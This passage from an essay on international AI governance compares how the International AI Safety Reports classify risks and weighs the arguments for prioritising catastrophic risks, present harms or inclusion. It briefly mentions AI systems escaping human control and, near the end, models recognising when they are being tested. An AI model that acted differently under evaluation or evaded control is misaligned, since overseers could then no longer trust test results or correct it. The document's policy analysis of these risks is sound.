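The respondents also do not represent the public. Organisations with staff who follow the UN are more likely to write to it, and one submission may represent millions of union members or a single professor. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports that France gathered the views of more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts before the Paris summit. That consultation had the same problem, because people who volunteer for a consultation on AI probably care more about the subject than other people do. A poll of randomly chosen people would correct this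 bias, but it would still measure how worried people are, which may depend as much on recent news as on the size of the danger.

### How the International AI Safety Reports sort risks

Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The list of nominators includes China, India, Kenya and the EU, but not the United States. The writers had full control over the content and made no specific policy recommendations.

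Bengio and colleagues group risks by how the harm comes about:

| Category | Risks in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; threats to human autonomy |

This is a classification, not a risk ranking. It groups unreliable systems with loss of control because both involve an AI system that does not work as intended, although an unreliable system might produce a wrong invoice and loss of control might produce a catastrophe. The order of the chapters does not rank the risks either, and page counts would be a poor substitute. Loss of control gets the most space, at about eight pages, but each of the other seven risks gets at least about five.

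The main change in 2026 was a narrower scope. The first edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It explained that careful analysis is most useful there because uncertainty is especially high, and that others, including the UN's scientific panel, were assessing the broader concerns. British officials had used almost the same reasoning in 2023 to limit the agenda at Bletchley Park.

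The scientists had divided the work for reasons unrelated to how serious bias is, so the difference between the two tables of contents does not show that they had stopped worrying about it. They narrowed their subject in the same period as the summits broadened theirs, so the assessments and agendas moved in opposite directions without any disagreement over the facts.

Bengio and colleagues write that some "emerging" risks are already causing documented harm, such as fraud and fake intimate images, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. They found little systematic data on how common or serious even the documented harms are. It would therefore be hard to fill in the second and third rows of the table in the worked example with real numbers, as well as the first.

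The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer harm that earlier action could have prevented. To help with this, the report's second edition uses forecasts and scenarios based on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Better forecasts would improve a ranking, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

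### Severe and irreversible risks first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticised the Paris summit for abandoning frontier safety, advocates putting extreme risks first. The reasoning is that societies can learn from some harms after they occur. If a bank's software treats applicants unfairly, regulators can fine the bank, compensate the victims and write a better rule. Nobody can do the same after an engineered pandemic has killed millions of people or an AI system has permanently escaped control, so governments have to prevent such events before they have seen one. Leaders' time is also scarce, and few other meetings deal with these dangers.

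Some human rights advocates argue on similar grounds. The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from the Institute for Human Rights and Business calls safe AI "foundational" and justifies the institute's four priorities by citing "systemic, cross-border, and potentially irreversible risks". Guterres also raised irreversibility in Geneva, saying that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed."

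Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, rejects part of this in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (2026). She wanted the Dialogue to include "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". In her view, people design AI and in most cases sell it, so governments should hold its makers to due diligence and legal liability. Her objection applies to the idea of AI as a threat in its own right, and much less to a person who uses AI to make a weapon. Human control of AI is also among the first things she asked for.

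Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage it causes, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the company's assets, and a court could act only afterwards. Bryson's approach would therefore need safety requirements that apply in advance, and due diligence could provide a basis for them.

Another objection is that very large harms can dominate any calculation. In the worked example, the pathogen has a higher expected harm than biased lending if its chance is above 0.6%. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.5% from one of 0.7%, so someone who wanted to rank the pathogen first could always choose a suitable number. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust precise rankings, but a poor reason to ignore the risk, because the true chance could also be several times higher.

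### Exclusion and present harms first

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) told the UN that the Dialogue should "move beyond a narrow focus" on AI safety, a focus it associated with past AI summits. It wanted governments to address harms that people already experience in many countries, especially in the Global South. A worker unfairly dismissed by an algorithm needs a remedy this year, and has less influence over an international agenda than an AI company does.

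Other governments and campaigners worry about people without access to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population used AI in some countries by early 2026, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. Countries that fall behind now may struggle to catch up, so exclusion could also do lasting damage.

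These two complaints often appear together, but they can lead to different policies. Someone worried about exclusion may want AI to spread faster, while someone worried about algorithmic dismissals may want to stop certain uses. The Global South Alliance, made up of civil society groups, asked the UN to work out how to apply moratoria to AI systems that pose unacceptable risks (GSA, 2026). That would be stricter than anything governments agreed at the safety summits.

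As its critics say, the safety agenda gave little attention to present harms in 2023. However, those harms received little more attention when safety lost its place in Paris and New Delhi, so the focus on safety had probably not kept them off the agenda.

Not all advocates for the Global South want less work on frontier AI. In its submission to the United Nations, the Global Digital Justice Forum chose safe AI as a priority and cited the growing evidence of harm in the International AI Safety Report. Jahangir and Hendrix report that at the General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan's condition is reasonable. If a few rich countries decide which models are too dangerous to share, they have to show that the limits also apply to them.

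### Safety and benefit as complements

A third argument is that governments can both prevent harm and spread benefits, without having to choose between them. Estonia's UN ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, told the Dialogue he co-chaired that people could fully realise AI's opportunities only if the technology was safe and grounded in international law and human rights. Guterres cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as fields where people trust the technology because governments held its makers to account.

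India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, took the same view in a foreword to the second International AI Safety Report. He wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and that for the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion. He also highlighted dangerous-capability thresholds. The foreword appeared in February 2026. His government hosted the New Delhi summit that month, and the summit's declaration contains neither the word "safety" nor any threshold.

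The argument is convincing for harms that users notice. A hospital will stop using diagnostic software that keeps missing tumours, so improving its accuracy protects patients and encourages adoption. The argument is less convincing when the harm falls on people who are not customers, because a developer could gain sales by leaving out a safeguard that slows its model down.

Safety and benefit compete for time and money in the short run, even where they support each other in the long run. A health ministry with ten AI engineers has to decide how many should install systems and how many should test them. A summit host faces a similar choice when ministers have two hours for discussion. If the two aims are complementary, the host has a reason to keep both on the agenda but still has to decide which should come first.

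Civil society groups have found some common ground. The Global Digital Rights Coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance emphasised different things in their submissions, but after the Dialogue they joined two other coalitions in a statement of shared priorities (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026). Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026) compares four recent open letters on AI governance and finds more agreement on the problems than on the remedies. Governments and companies are further apart. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that they disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

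### Facts and values in the dispute

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but others are about what people owe each other:

| Argument | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks first | How likely is AI to help cause mass deaths or escape control? Could societies recover? | How much should a small chance of catastrophe count beside smaller but certain harms? How much do future people matter? |
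| Exclusion and present harms first | How many people does AI already harm? How much do countries lose without it? | Should harm to people with little power count for more? Is a missed benefit as bad as an injury? |
| Safety and benefit as complements | Do safer systems spread faster? How often do safeguards reduce access? | How much benefit should people give up when the two conflict? |

The worked example contains value judgements too. By multiplying chance by harm, the planners treated a 1% chance of losing a million units as being as bad as a certain loss of 10,000. Many people would pay extra to avoid the catastrophe, as they do when they buy house insurance that costs more than their expected loss. Others would give priority to people who are certain to suffer. The planners also counted each unit equally, whether the victim was rich or poor.

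People sometimes argue about values as if they were facts. Abhishek Singh, an organiser of the New Delhi summit, said that the worst had not come true in two years. That is a factual claim, and new evidence could change his mind. But a health minister who puts clinics before pandemic safeguards may accept every forecast of the danger and still think that patients who are ill today should come first. More research on pathogens would not change that minister's mind, though funding for both might.

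Some disagreements also disappear once people distinguish whether a risk is present from whether it is severe. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, writes that AI risks are "at our front door". A cyberattack that closes a hospital is a present harm, and it would also be severe if an AI agent could repeat it against every hospital in a country. People who focus on present harms and people who focus on severe ones both have reason to support work to prevent such attacks, which may help explain why security has kept its place on agendas better than other safety subjects.

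### Whether safety work fell with the language

If governments' words at summits determined how much safety work took place, there should have been less of it after Paris. The record is mixed:

| Kind of work | Before the Paris summit | Since the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Three leading developers had one before the Seoul summit | 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 |
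| Law | The EU had passed its AI Act, but not the detailed code for frontier models | The EU's code and California's Senate Bill 53 require safety frameworks |
| British institute | Tested frontier models, with bias in its remit | Still studies misuse and loss of control, but no longer focuses on bias |
| US institute | Had begun testing and published research | Still has testing among its tasks, but has stopped publishing research |
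| Joint work by governments | Named severe risks and planned to propose thresholds for them | Joint guidance on testing methods, but no common thresholds |

Companies and lawmakers did more after the forums' language weakened. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or revised a risk management framework, though they note that most risk management is still voluntary. The count somewhat overstates the growth because it includes revisions of existing frameworks. Still, by 2026 a company that had promised nothing in 2023 could be breaking California law if it failed to publish a framework.

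Summit language may still matter, because its effects may take time. Some of the frameworks companies published in 2025, for instance, followed from promises they made in Seoul in 2024. If a summit takes a year or two to influence companies and laws, the effects of Paris and New Delhi may not be visible until 2027 or later. The New Delhi commitments, however, set no new safety deadline for companies.

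The amount of work also doesn't show whether it is enough. An institute that runs as many tests as it did in 2024 may learn less from them, because models can now recognise some tests, as Bengio and colleagues and the UN's scientific panel both warned.

The decline is clearest in the work that governments have to do together. Britain can test a model and California can fine a developer without anyone else's consent, but neither can decide for other countries how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release. In Seoul, ministers planned shared thresholds that could have settled this, but those thresholds have not become a common standard.
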